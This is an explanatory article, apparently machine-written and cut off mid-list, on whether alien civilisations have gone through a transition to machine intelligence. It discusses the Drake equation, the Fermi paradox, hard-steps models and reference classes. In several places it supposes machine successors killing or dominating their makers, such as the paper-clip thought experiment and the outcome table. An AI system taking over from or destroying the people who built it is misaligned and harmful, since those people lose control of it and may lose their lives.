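# Have other civilisations been through the transition to machine intelligence, and could we learn from them?

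## The question and the ideas behind it

Other intelligent societies, if any exist, may already have reached the point humanity is now approaching, where machines begin to outthink their builders. Writers on astronomy, philosophy and artificial intelligence have asked how likely this is, and whether the fate of such societies could teach humans anything about their own. In this discussion, a technological civilisation is a society that can build radio transmitters, rockets and computers, whatever its biology. It goes through the transition to machine intelligence when machines replace biological beings as its most capable minds. Astronomers have not yet found another technological civilisation, so the discussion rests on that absence and on our own example.

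In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, touched on the subject at Davos, in a session on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all mental work). According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei described a scene from *Contact*, the film of a novel by the astronomer Carl Sagan. An international panel choosing someone to meet an alien civilisation asks a candidate what single question she would put to the aliens. She says she would ask how they got through their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei said the scene had stayed with him for about 20 years, and that he had built a new essay on the risks of AI around it.

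Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* to Monday 26 January, the week after the session. In the essay, Amodei quotes the film's line and adds, "I wish we had the aliens' answer to guide us." Near the end, he imagines the same story on thousands of worlds. A species learns to use tools, survives industrialisation and nuclear weapons if it is lucky, and then faces its hardest test when it learns to make machines that think.

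Late in the Davos session, an audience member who had co-founded a company that builds data centres in space raised the Fermi paradox, the tension between the many places where civilisations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. He called it the strongest argument he knew for pessimism about AI, because perhaps nobody is out there because civilisations' own inventions destroy them. Hassabis answered that this "can't be the reason". If technology had killed its makers, he said, humans ought to see the technology, such as "paper clips coming towards us from some part of the galaxy". He was alluding to a thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making paper clips turns everything within reach into them. Nobody sees Dyson spheres either, the shells of collectors that an advanced society might build around a star to gather its light. Hassabis guessed that humanity is already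 past the hardest step towards becoming a visible civilisation, which was probably the evolution of multicellular life. He did not take this as reassurance about what comes next, which he said was for humanity to write.

Hassabis's reply holds only if a machine that outlived its makers would spread and be visible, which is open to dispute. But the exchange shows the two ways anyone could learn another civilisation's history. One is to ask, as Amodei would like to, which depends on a message or some other record. The other is to infer it from silence, as Hassabis does, which depends on a theory of what a successful or ruined civilisation would look like from a great distance, and on a search good enough to have detected one.

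### From von Hoerner to Amodei

The idea that older civilisations have already faced the dangers of technology goes back to the first years of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In *The search for signals from other civilizations*, the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner (1961) argued that the struggle for domination and the wish for an easy life had driven technology on Earth. He expected the first to end in destruction and the second in degeneration. He listed four ways a technological civilisation could end: the death of all life on the planet, the death of the intelligent species alone, physical or mental decline, and a loss of interest in science. He estimated that such civilisations last 6,500 years on average and that neighbours are on average 1,000 light-years apart. A question and its answer would then take 2,000 years, nearly a third of a lifetime, and he warns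 in his subtitle that the wait may outlast "the technical state of mind". He calculated that a first contact would have a 0.5% chance of being with a civilisation in humanity's own phase, and that the most likely partner would be about 12,000 years old.

A partner that old might have something to teach us, and the headline of Time's report on the paper, *Advice from Space*, reflected that hope. Von Hoerner later gave a reason for the hope. When Mirjana Gearhart asked him in *von Hoerner on SETI* whether contact would benefit humanity, he replied that anyone who made contact would have survived, and so "must have solved the problems we are facing". Sagan's *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1979), published two months later in the same magazine as the interview, described "the period of technological adolescence we are now passing through" and said that a single message would prove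 that a civilisation can live through it. *Contact* later brought the phrase "technological adolescence" to a much wider public.

The dangers that Sagan had in mind in 1979 were nuclear arsenals, national rivalries, population growth, poverty, shortages and damage to the environment. He did not include thinking machines, which Amodei adds to the list. The death of a civilisation from one of the older dangers would naturally explain its silence, since a nuclear war, for example, leaves only inactive ruins. Destruction by AI may not explain silence, because a superintelligence, meaning a machine intelligence far more capable than its makers in nearly every field, might destroy them and carry on as a machine successor. Hassabis based his argument on this possibility.

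### The Drake equation

Frank Drake, the astronomer who ran the first radio search for other civilisations, gave the field its standard way of counting them. Astronomers discussed his method at a conference at Green Bank, West Virginia, in November 1961. The equation estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that are detectable at present:

N = R\* × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

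- R\* is the average number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- f<sub>p</sub> is the fraction of stars that have planets.
- n<sub>e</sub> is the average number of planets suited to life around each such star.
- f<sub>l</sub> is the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins.
- f<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves.
- f<sub>c</sub> is the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology detectable from other stars.
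- L is longevity, the average number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable.

Multiplying the first six factors gives a birth rate, the number of new civilisations per year. Multiplying that rate by their average lifetime gives the number in existence at any one time, just as a college that admits 1,000 students a year for a four-year course has about 4,000 enrolled. Centauri Dreams' *Technosignatures and the Age of Civilizations* (2021) recalls that Drake used to set N equal to L, which assumes a birth rate of one a year. On that assumption, von Hoerner's 6,500 years would mean 6,500 civilisations in the galaxy today. Sagan and his colleagues arrived at about a million, which on the same assumption requires an average lifetime of a million years. Even a million civilisations would be sparse. If the galaxy has 250 billion stars, the upper estimate, there would be one civilisation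 for every 250,000 stars. Sagan called all such estimates "little better than guesses", because the later factors are almost unknown.

L, the factor most closely tied to the fate of civilisations, measures how long they stay detectable, though it is easily misread as how long they survive. *The Rise and Fall of Civilizations* (2015), a history of the idea, argues that nobody could have formulated L in its modern sense before the end of the nineteenth century, because it combines old notions of rise and fall with much newer science and technology. In von Hoerner's fourth ending, a civilisation loses interest in science, which ends L while everyone is still alive. He took this possibility seriously, and elsewhere described the present dominance of science and technology as "just one link in a long chain". A machine successor that kept transmitting would instead extend L long after its makers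 had died, so even an exact value for L would leave open whether the makers survive.

N also includes only civilisations that are detectable now, whereas anyone who wants to learn from other transitions cares about every civilisation that ever went through one. According to Centauri Dreams, the astronomers Amedeo Balbi and Milan Ćirković reason that if technosignatures (observable traces of technology) have appeared at a steady rate, the fraction detectable today is L divided by the age of the galaxy, roughly 10 billion years. If L is 10,000 years, one in a million is detectable, so a galaxy with one detectable civilisation has had about a million in total.

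### The Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and the past light cone

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who discussed the missing aliens with colleagues in 1950. We could easily have missed a radio signal in a few decades of listening. It is harder to explain why we see no visitors and no engineering on the scale of stars, because a civilisation that spreads has had ample time to reach us. In 1975 Michael Hart calculated that a wave of ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and losing no time at each stop, would cross the galaxy in about 650,000 years. Von Hoerner told Gearhart that the galaxy might hold a billion habitable planets, and that the wave could have started from any of them some 4 billion years ago. An explanation based on aliens' preferences, such as caution or boredom, has to apply to every civilisation, because a single exception would have been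 enough to start the wave. Von Hoerner doubted that any such rule would hold in a billion cases.

Sagan was less impressed by these arguments, which he thought rest on guesses about the intentions of beings far more advanced than humans. He compared humanity to an isolated people in the Amazon basin who cannot detect the radio traffic around them. The Drake equation does not help much here. A contributor to Cato Unbound, an online magazine of debate, complained that its classic form corresponds to nothing observable. To compare it with observations, someone has to add a factor for colonisation and then work out what humans should expect to see.

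The economist Robin Hanson recast the puzzle in 1998. He laid out the steps that lead from dead matter to life that spreads through space: a suitable star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, animals that use tools, a civilisation like the present one, and finally colonisation. If M is the number of places where the sequence could begin, and p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on are the chances of passing each step, the expected number of civilisations that expand is

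M × p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>k</sub>

M is huge and nobody sees any expansion, so the product of the chances must be tiny. With von Hoerner's billion planets, it can hardly be much above one in a billion. Hanson calls whatever makes it so small the Great Filter, which may be one nearly impossible step or several hard ones. An early filter is one that humanity has already passed, as in Hassabis's guess about multicellular life, while a late filter is still ahead. Evidence that the steps already taken were easy makes a late filter more likely.

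The last step in Hanson's filter is expansion into space, so a society that lives contentedly at home for a billion years fails to pass it, as does one that wipes itself out. A late filter therefore need not mean extinction, though Hanson's argument is often used as if it did.

Distance also limits what we can learn from the silence. It is evidence only about events in our past light cone, which is the set of all places and times from which light could have reached us by now. If a planet 300 light-years away went through its transition to machine intelligence a century ago, light from that event won't reach us for another 200 years. For a galaxy 100 million light-years away, we have no information about the last 100 million years. Even within the light cone, the silence is evidence only about events bright or large enough for existing instruments to detect.

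### Survival and expansion

Someone planning for humanity's own transition mostly wants to know whether the civilisations that built machine intelligence survived. Astronomical observations can show whether a civilisation or its machines expanded into space, but the builders could have survived or died out in either case.

| | Something expands into space | Nothing expands into space |
|---|---|---|
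| **The makers survive** | The makers keep control of their machines and settle other stars with their help. | The makers come through safely, use their machines to live well, and stay on their home planet. |
| **The makers do not survive** | A machine successor kills its makers and goes on to mine other star systems. | The makers die in a plague that their machines designed, and the machines stop when the power fails. |

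An empty sky is evidence against the outcomes in the left-hand column. It doesn't help us distinguish between the two on the right, one of which is good and the other extinction. Hassabis's paper clips belong in the lower left cell, so their absence is not direct evidence about the lower right.

Makers who live on under machines they no longer control fall in the table's top row with other survivors, though many people would count that outcome as a disaster. Amodei writes of "slavery" alongside destruction when he describes what failing the test would mean.

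### What learning from others would require

Humans could learn from another civilisation's transition only if that civilisation existed, its case was similar enough to ours for the lesson to apply, and a record of it could reach us. The chance of learning is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. With invented probabilities of 90% for existence, 50% for similarity and 1% for a record, the overall chance is under half a percent. Finding more habitable planets would raise the first probability but might not raise the last.

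Von Hoerner told Gearhart that humans should assume they are typical, because with a sample of one, the best estimate of the average is that one case. But a sample of one gives no estimate of the error, and he conceded that we have "not the slightest idea of how wrong it is". This makes the argument a weak basis for a lesson about AI, because the details of how a society builds its machines, and how many rivals are building them at once, could decide the result.

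Even in a crowded galaxy, a record may not reach us. The 1973 paper *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* suggests that societies more than about a thousand years ahead of humanity would use technologies that humans cannot detect and would have little interest in talking. In that case only about one technical civilisation in 10,000 is within reach, which leaves about a hundred of Sagan's million, and the nearest is some 10,000 light-years away. Even at Sagan's average spacing of 300 light-years, a question and its reply would take 600 years, far too long for a society that expects its transition within decades.

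So Amodei's question would almost certainly not be answered in time, and any help would have to come from something already sent or left behind. Von Hoerner did not think this a great loss. He pointed out that the ancient Greeks shaped Western civilisation through a few books and some art, though later readers could not ask them questions. But those readers were human, and there was an unbroken line of people who could teach them Greek.

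## How many civilisations may have reached this stage before us

Nobody knows whether any other technological civilisation has existed. Ours is the only known case, and we would observe it whether such civilisations were common or almost impossible, because only a species that already exists can ask the question. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when observers are more likely to see some cases than others.

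Astronomers know roughly how many planets life could have evolved on, and geologists know roughly when the main steps towards humans happened on Earth. Published estimates based on this knowledge count civilisations that reached about humanity's stage, with industry or radio. The number that went through the transition to machine intelligence can be no larger, and may be smaller because some civilisations may have stopped before they built thinking machines.

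### How small the odds would have to be

Where the Drake equation counts the civilisations detectable now, Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, asked whether anyone else has ever existed. For that question it doesn't matter how long a civilisation lasts, so they dropped longevity, L, and grouped the remaining factors into two:

A = N<sub>ast</sub> × f<sub>bt</sub>

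A is the number of technological species that have ever arisen in some region of space. N<sub>ast</sub> is the number of planets there in habitable zones, the orbits where a planet can have liquid water on its surface. The last term, f<sub>bt</sub>, is the chance that such a planet ever develops life, then intelligence, then technology.

Surveys of planets around other stars have made the first factor measurable. Frank and Sullivan take almost every star to have planets, with one habitable-zone planet for every five stars. That gives about 60 billion such planets in the Milky Way and 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> in the observable universe. Multiplying these totals by different values of f<sub>bt</sub> shows how much depends on it:

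| Chance that a habitable-zone planet ever produces a technological civilisation | Expected number in the history of the Milky Way | Expected number in the history of the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 60,000 | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 1 in 60 billion | 1 | about 70 billion |
| 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.00006 | 4 million |
| 1 in 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | almost 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> | almost 0 | almost 0 |

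The threshold for the galaxy is therefore 1 in 60 billion. If the odds are better than that, humanity is probably not the first technological species in the Milky Way. By the same standard, the threshold for the observable universe is 1 in 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The paper's headline figure, about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, is stricter because it sets A at 0.01, which means that a hundred reruns of cosmic history would produce only one civilisation in total.

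An earlier paper by the same two authors, *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013), calculated that even at odds of one in a million billion, at least 1,000 species in our region of the cosmos would have passed through "the transition humanity faces today". They meant the transition to sustainable energy use. They hoped a sample of this size would make it meaningful to speak of an average lifetime for such species, and to model why some collapse.

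But this threshold is not evidence that anyone else existed, because it comes entirely from counting planets. Frank and Sullivan leave f<sub>bt</sub> "statistically unknown". Odds as small as 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> are easy to reach in chemistry, so a threshold that low doesn't mean there must have been others. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, point out that if an evolutionary step needs one particular combination of yes-or-no features, each extra feature halves the chance of hitting on it at random. Eighty features bring the odds for a single try down to about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. A planet's oceans allow an enormous number of tries, but nobody knows how many features the origin of life required.

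### A large average and an empty galaxy

One way to get a number anyway is to make a best guess for each factor and multiply them. A small example shows the problem with this. Suppose the galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets besides Earth, and biologists cannot decide between two theories of how life begins. If the first is right, one planet in 10 million produces a civilisation, so the expected number is 1,000. If the second is right, only one in a million billion does, so the expected number is 0.00001.

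If the two theories are equally likely, the mean is 500 civilisations, but the chance that there are none is about 50%, because the galaxy is almost certainly empty if the second theory is right. Someone who first averaged the two odds and then treated the average as known would also expect 500 civilisations. They would find the silence astonishing, because they would put the chance of an empty galaxy at e<sup>−500</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>217</sup>.

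Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this mistake is largely responsible for the paradox. In their example, nine factors are multiplied together, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average, 0.1, gives an expected 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and a 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup> chance that there are none. When they instead drew each factor at random, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The mean is still 100, but a minority of very high draws raises it, and half of all draws predict fewer than about nine civilisations.

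They then turned to the Drake equation itself and randomly combined the values that earlier authors had proposed for each factor. This gave a mean of 53 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy, with a 30% chance that the expected number is below one. Next they replaced the published guesses with their own ranges, such as 100 years to 10 billion years for L. The range for the origin of life is by far the widest, because nobody knows how often the right chemical events occur or how much of a young planet is suitable for them. They gave it a generous middle value of one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (powers of ten).

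With these ranges, the mean number of civilisations was 27 million and the median was 0.32. The paper treats an expected number below one as meaning that we are alone, and the chance of this was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Taking into account that we have seen no sign of other civilisations raised the chance to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy, and to between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. Failed radio searches account for only a few percentage points of the increase. The highest figures come from the absence of any settlement near us, so they depend on the assumption that civilisations spread.

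These are all degrees of belief, and they depend on how uncertain we think we are about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues found a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy even when they set every other factor to its most optimistic published value. Good evidence that life starts easily, such as a second, independent origin of life in the solar system, could justify rejecting the lower part of their range for how often life starts. The same equation would then give a galaxy with many civilisations.

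Their figures leave out civilisations that are no longer detectable. Replacing L with the age of the galaxy includes them, making N a count of every civilisation that has ever arisen. With their other ranges unchanged, this lowers the 52% only to about 44%, because the uncertainty about how life begins is much greater than the uncertainty about how long civilisations last.

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that this treatment ignores the one civilisation we know about. If a coin has landed heads many times in a row, the run is evidence that the coin has two heads, even though it has already happened. In the same way, they argue, humanity's existence is evidence against theories on which the observable universe would probably have produced no civilisations. They rule out any expected number of civilisations below 0.051, since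 the chance of even one would then be under 5%. In their rerun of the 2018 calculation, this cuts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%, but the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only from 48% to 32%.

They concede that statisticians and philosophers dispute the premise. Another difficulty is that the observable universe is only the region around whoever is looking. If space extends far beyond it, civilisations will arise somewhere even at much worse odds, and each will find at least one civilisation, itself, in the region it can observe. Our existence would then show only that the odds are good enough for a civilisation to arise somewhere in all of space, which is a far weaker limit.

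### Carter's hard steps

Another argument starts from when humans appeared. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old when intelligent life emerged, and that the Sun's main lifetime is about 10 billion years. The first period depends on biological evolution and the second on nuclear fusion, so there is no obvious reason for them to be within a factor of two of each other.

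Carter considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve on a planet that stayed habitable indefinitely. If that time were much shorter than the life of a star, we should have appeared much earlier. If it were about the same, that would be an unexplained coincidence. The remaining possibility is that it is much longer, in which case most planets never produce observers, and the few that do must do so before their star makes them uninhabitable. Observers on those planets would find that they had arrived late, as we do.

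Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, attributes the long typical time to a few "hard steps", each of which is unlikely to happen in the time available. He compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws and hard with only a dozen. If evolution has to pass n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. With five steps, halving the time cuts the chance to one thirty-second, so of the rare planets that complete them all, only one in 32 does so in the first half of its habitable period. On planets that complete every step, the steps are on average evenly spaced, and the last comes at a fraction n/(n + 1) of the habitable period.

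This lets us estimate n from the time the Earth has left. Carter originally assumed another 5 billion years, which implied only one or two hard steps. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" (quoted in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, 2026). Later climate studies suggested that the brightening Sun will end favourable conditions in about 1 billion years. On that estimate, humans appeared about five-sixths of the way through the habitable period, which points to n = 5, though Carter thought anything from four to eight plausible. Robin Hanson and colleagues later used the same power law in their model of expanding civilisations.

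We can use the timing to estimate the number of hard steps but not how hard they were, because the individual rates cancel out of the formula. The dates therefore fit both of the following cases equally well. If a planet has a one in ten chance of completing each of five steps, one planet in 100,000 completes them all, and the Milky Way's 60 billion habitable-zone planets have produced about 600,000 civilisations. If the chance is one in a thousand for each step, the galaxy has probably produced only us, though the observable universe has still produced about 4 million civilisations.

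Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve. They considered four steps (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and initially assumed almost nothing about how long each usually takes, allowing anything from the doubling time of fast-growing bacteria to 10<sup>19</sup> years. Using the fossil dates raised their probability that the overall odds are below 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, close to Frank and Sullivan's strict threshold, from 29% to 89%.

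That shift is large, but much of its size comes from the paper's upper limit on how long a step could typically take. The dates are strong evidence against very fast steps, but they can't distinguish slow steps from extremely slow ones. With a limit of 10 billion years, there would be about a 50% probability that the overall odds are better than 1 in 100, though the paper considers limits that low unreasonable. The paper also acknowledges that its result would be greatly undermined by the Self-Indication Assumption, the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. It doesn't adopt this rule because the rule favours almost any theory with enough observers in it.

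### A history without hard steps

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence normally evolves quickly because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay on Earth. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, which is that the planet was not fit for humans or for some of their ancestors for most of its history.

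The main example is oxygen. The early atmosphere had almost none, and it became a permanent component only after about half of Earth's history had passed. Judging by the highest settlements where people live today, humans need at least 53 to 59% of the present level. The air has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the planet's history. Open fires need about 88% of the present level, so an industrial society that depends on combustion also couldn't have arisen until there was enough oxygen. On this account, humans appeared late because the conditions they require developed late, and no improbable event is needed to explain the timing.

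Mills and colleagues also question the other main argument for hard steps, that each supposed step seems to have happened only once. A successful newcomer may fill all the available niches and prevent a repeat. Early life, for example, may have eaten or outcompeted any life that started later, and the oxygen that its descendants released destroyed the conditions in which life had started. Alternatively, a step may have happened several times but left only one surviving line. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once. Then they found that a small group of amoebae had independently done much the same around 100 million years ago. Only three species of that group are known, and if they had died out long ago, fossil hunters would almost certainly never have recognised them as a second case.

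The paper does not claim to have refuted Carter. A planet with a different mass, composition or orbit might gain oxygen too late or never, and if the Earth's oxygenation was luck, there were still hard steps, but geological ones. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the environment caused long delays and builds them into Carter's model. After each hard step he adds a period in which the next one cannot happen because the planet is still changing. With total delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three. As candidates, he suggests oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the emergence of humans. He includes humans because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years.

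Mills and colleagues have weakened the argument that our late appearance on Earth means civilisations are rare, since a late appearance no longer requires improbable steps. This isn't positive evidence that the steps were easy, and the possible number of civilisations still varies widely. If there are no hard steps, the number depends mainly on how many planets share the Earth's starting conditions and are old enough. If that were true of one habitable-zone planet in a thousand, the Milky Way would have had about 60 million civilisations. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) explores the limiting case in which every Earth-like habitable planet eventually produces a technological species. If Carter's hard steps exist, the total could be anywhere from one to hundreds of thousands.

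Telescopes may narrow this range. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets. Watson expects that astronomers will almost certainly find none produced by life. He warns that some lifeless reactions also release oxygen, so observers should look for methane alongside it, because that combination is hard to maintain without life. Finding that oxygen-rich planets are common in the galaxy would remove one of the best candidates for a hard step, though the later steps to intelligence and technology could still be hard.

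### Existence and access

Even if civilisations very rarely arise, a large enough universe would probably contain others besides ours. Suppose each habitable planet has a 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> chance of producing one. The observable universe would then almost certainly contain no civilisation but ours, yet a region 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> times as large would contain one on average. Cosmologists don't know whether space is infinite. If it is, and conditions elsewhere resemble those here, then infinitely many other civilisations almost certainly exist, and many of them have built machines more intelligent than themselves. We could not learn from those beyond the observable universe, because only events in our past light cone can have left evidence here.

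Sandberg and colleagues describe an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark that the nearest civilisation probably lies outside the observable universe. He treats the typical distance between civilisations as equally likely to fall in any power of ten. If the silence rules out neighbours within our galaxy, which is about 10<sup>21</sup> metres across, only six powers of ten remain before the edge of the observable universe at about 10<sup>27</sup> metres, while the number beyond it is unlimited. The conclusion depends almost entirely on setting no upper limit on the distance, and Sandberg and colleagues prefer ranges based on what scientists know about chemistry and biology. They nevertheless reach a similar conclusion, that other civilisations are "quite possibly beyond the cosmological horizon and forever unreachable".

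The observable universe also provides less evidence than its 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> habitable-zone planets suggest. The light we see from the more distant galaxies left them at least 10 billion years ago, when the universe was less than 4 billion years old. No planet there had existed for as long as the Earth took to produce humans. Unless evolution ran faster there, any civilisations in those galaxies arose too recently for evidence of them to have reached us.

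The Milky Way is much more accessible. It is about 100,000 light-years across, so light from anything that happened in it more than 100,000 years ago, which is nearly all of its history, has had time to reach us. For anyone who hopes to learn from another civilisation, the threshold of 1 in 60 billion for the galaxy therefore matters far more than the one for the observable universe. A civilisation that died out in the galaxy 5 million years ago could still have left something to find, although its last radio signals passed the Earth long before anyone was here to receive them.

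## Whether another civilisation's transition would resemble ours

Suppose someone found the remains of a civilisation and worked out that its own machines had killed it 5 million years ago. That would be bad news for humanity only if similar causes were at work here. The warning would apply closely to humans if rival governments had rushed to build the machines before anyone understood them, but hardly at all if the machines had disrupted a chemical signal that their makers needed to breed.

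Other civilisations' survival is evidence about our own chances only to the extent that the outcomes have shared causes. If every civilisation has the same unknown chance of surviving its transition, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the estimate for humanity starts at 50%. Learning of one survivor raises it to 67%, and learning of ten survivors and no failures raises it to 92%. If each civilisation's chance instead depends entirely on its own circumstances, the estimate stays at 50% however many survivors we find. Someone who gave these two views equal weight would raise their estimate from 50% to only 58% after learning of one survivor.

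### The reference class

A reference class is the group of cases that someone counts together when estimating a chance. An insurer working out the risk of fire in a house can count all houses, all wooden houses, or all wooden houses with a certain kind of wiring. The narrower classes fit the house better but contain fewer examples. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem: every case belongs to many classes, and no general rule picks out the right one. (The Self-Sampling Assumption also uses a reference class, but a class of observers rather than civilisations.)

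For the transition to machine intelligence, the record changes completely with the width of the class:

| Reference class | Known members | Their record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Any tool users | Humans, their extinct relatives, chimpanzees, some crows | Only one species has built a computer, and several of the others have died out |
| Any builders of computers | Humans | Still alive after about 80 years |
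| Any builders of machines more capable than themselves | None yet | None |

The widest reference class has many members, but it includes cases like the extinction of the Neanderthals, which machines did not cause. The narrowest class fits our transition best but is empty, so a single alien case would be its first member.

One way to decide how wide a reference class to use is to ask what causes the outcome. *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* counts "Species with Energy-Intensive Technology", a sensible class for a paper about sustainability because heavy energy use alters a planet. For machine intelligence, how the machines are built may matter more than their makers' biology. Some makers might copy their own brains, some might write every rule by hand, and others might train machines on examples, as humans mostly do now. A lesson about how trained machines go wrong could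 be useful to humans even if it came from makers with a very different biology.

### Convergence and contingency

Biologists speak of convergence when separate lineages arrive at the same result, and of contingency when the result depends on accidents along the way. The more civilisations converge, the more another civilisation's transition should resemble ours.

Physics gives the strongest reason to expect some similarity. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (2017) argues that the laws of thermodynamics hold on all planets, so any other energy-intensive civilisation must have caused changes to its planet similar to those on Earth. Physics also constrains thinking machines, which need energy, give off heat and cannot exchange signals faster than light. But these limits leave builders a great deal of choice, and allow both machines that obey their makers and machines that kill them.

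There is more dispute about natural selection. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of animals started again from the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, small accidents would change its course and nothing like humans would appear. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils with many strange animals that seemed to have left no descendants, although nothing about their bodies suggested they would die out. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly arrives at the same solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately. He thought something like human intelligence was close to inevitable once complex life had begun.

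Palaeontologists have since placed many of Gould's strange animals in familiar groups, which weakens his case. The problem with Conway Morris's examples is that they come from animals with a common ancestor and many of the same genes, which animals on another planet would not share. Advanced technology has appeared only once on Earth, but that may mean little, because the first species to succeed can keep others out of its niche. Mills and colleagues made this point about earlier steps in evolution.

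People in the Americas lived apart from those in Europe and Asia for more than 10,000 years, and both groups independently invented farming, cities and writing. But they had the same brains and hands, so we can't infer from this what another species would invent.

Competition might push even very different species in the same direction. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven J. Dick (2003) proposes the Intelligence Principle: "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He argues that a society that holds back does so at its peril. He concedes that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution and that he is extrapolating from current trends.

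His principle also assumes that a society benefits from building the more intelligent machine. Dick quotes MacGowan and Ordway, who wrote in 1966 that any society developing highly intelligent automata must resign itself to complete domination by them. If they were right, a society would gain nothing by building them first, and would go ahead only if it missed the danger, welcomed the outcome or could not get its rivals to stop as well.

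In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, and that human brains may already be close to the limit, while computers face no such restriction. This would explain how machines could overtake any biological species, but not why every species would build them. A society can also achieve more than the limits of a single brain would allow. Dick notes that the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, and in that time people have gone from stone tools to computers by sharing and storing what they know.

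### The postbiological universe

Dick concludes that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence is no longer biological. The first Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. He reasons that if intelligence took 5 billion years to evolve around them, the oldest civilisations could have arisen 7.5 billion years ago, or 4 to 5 billion years ago in our own galaxy. He also argues that a civilisation that lasts more than 1,000 years after inventing computers will almost certainly have turned into machines or given way to them. A biological phase of a few thousand years is tiny compared with a billion years, so he estimates that only one civilisation in a million is biological.

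Rees and Livio similarly suggest that machines may overtake humans within one or two centuries and then keep evolving for billions of years. If we detected an alien intelligence, it would therefore be very unlikely to still be in its brief organic phase.

Dick's estimate that one civilisation in a million is biological assumes that a biological phase of 1,000 years is followed by a machine phase of about a billion. If the machines last only 10,000 years, one civilisation in 11 is biological. The estimate also assumes that almost every long-lived civilisation makes the transition to machine intelligence. If one in a hundred stays biological and lasts as long as the machines, about 1% of existing civilisations are biological, which is 10,000 times Dick's estimate.

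Even if most old intelligences are machines, most transitions could still end in disaster. Suppose 99 civilisations in 100 destroy both themselves and their machines within decades, and the remaining one produces machines that run for a billion years. Nearly all intelligences would then be machines, yet a species about to build its first intelligent machine would have a 99% chance of destroying itself.

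The argument also leaves open what happens to the makers when their machines last. Dick cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected artificial descendants to sweep the human race away, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to move willingly into computers by having their brains scanned. Both futures are postbiological, but many people would call the first a catastrophe, while some would look forward to the second.

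### The Anthropocene Generalized

A more modest approach is to model only what all civilisations would have in common. Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues did this for environmental damage in *The Anthropocene Generalized* (2018). They asked whether other civilisations would cause something like the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which humans are a dominant force for change on Earth. In Scientific American's *Alien Anthropocene*, Adam Frank explained that the model relies on a few basic facts about life: organisms are born, consume energy, produce waste and die, and some reproduce. He thought this should hold "even if they're made of silicon".

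The model has two main variables, the size of the population and the state of the planet, and an equation describes how each changes. The population grows by using resources, which damages the planet, and a damaged planet can support fewer individuals. The simplest version has one resource. Another version lets the civilisation switch to a second, less damaging resource, much as we might switch from oil to solar power. The most complex version adds runaway effects, in which a planet pushed far enough goes on changing by itself.

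University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* describes four kinds of trajectory that came out of the model:

- In the sustainable case, population and temperature rise and then level off without a catastrophe.
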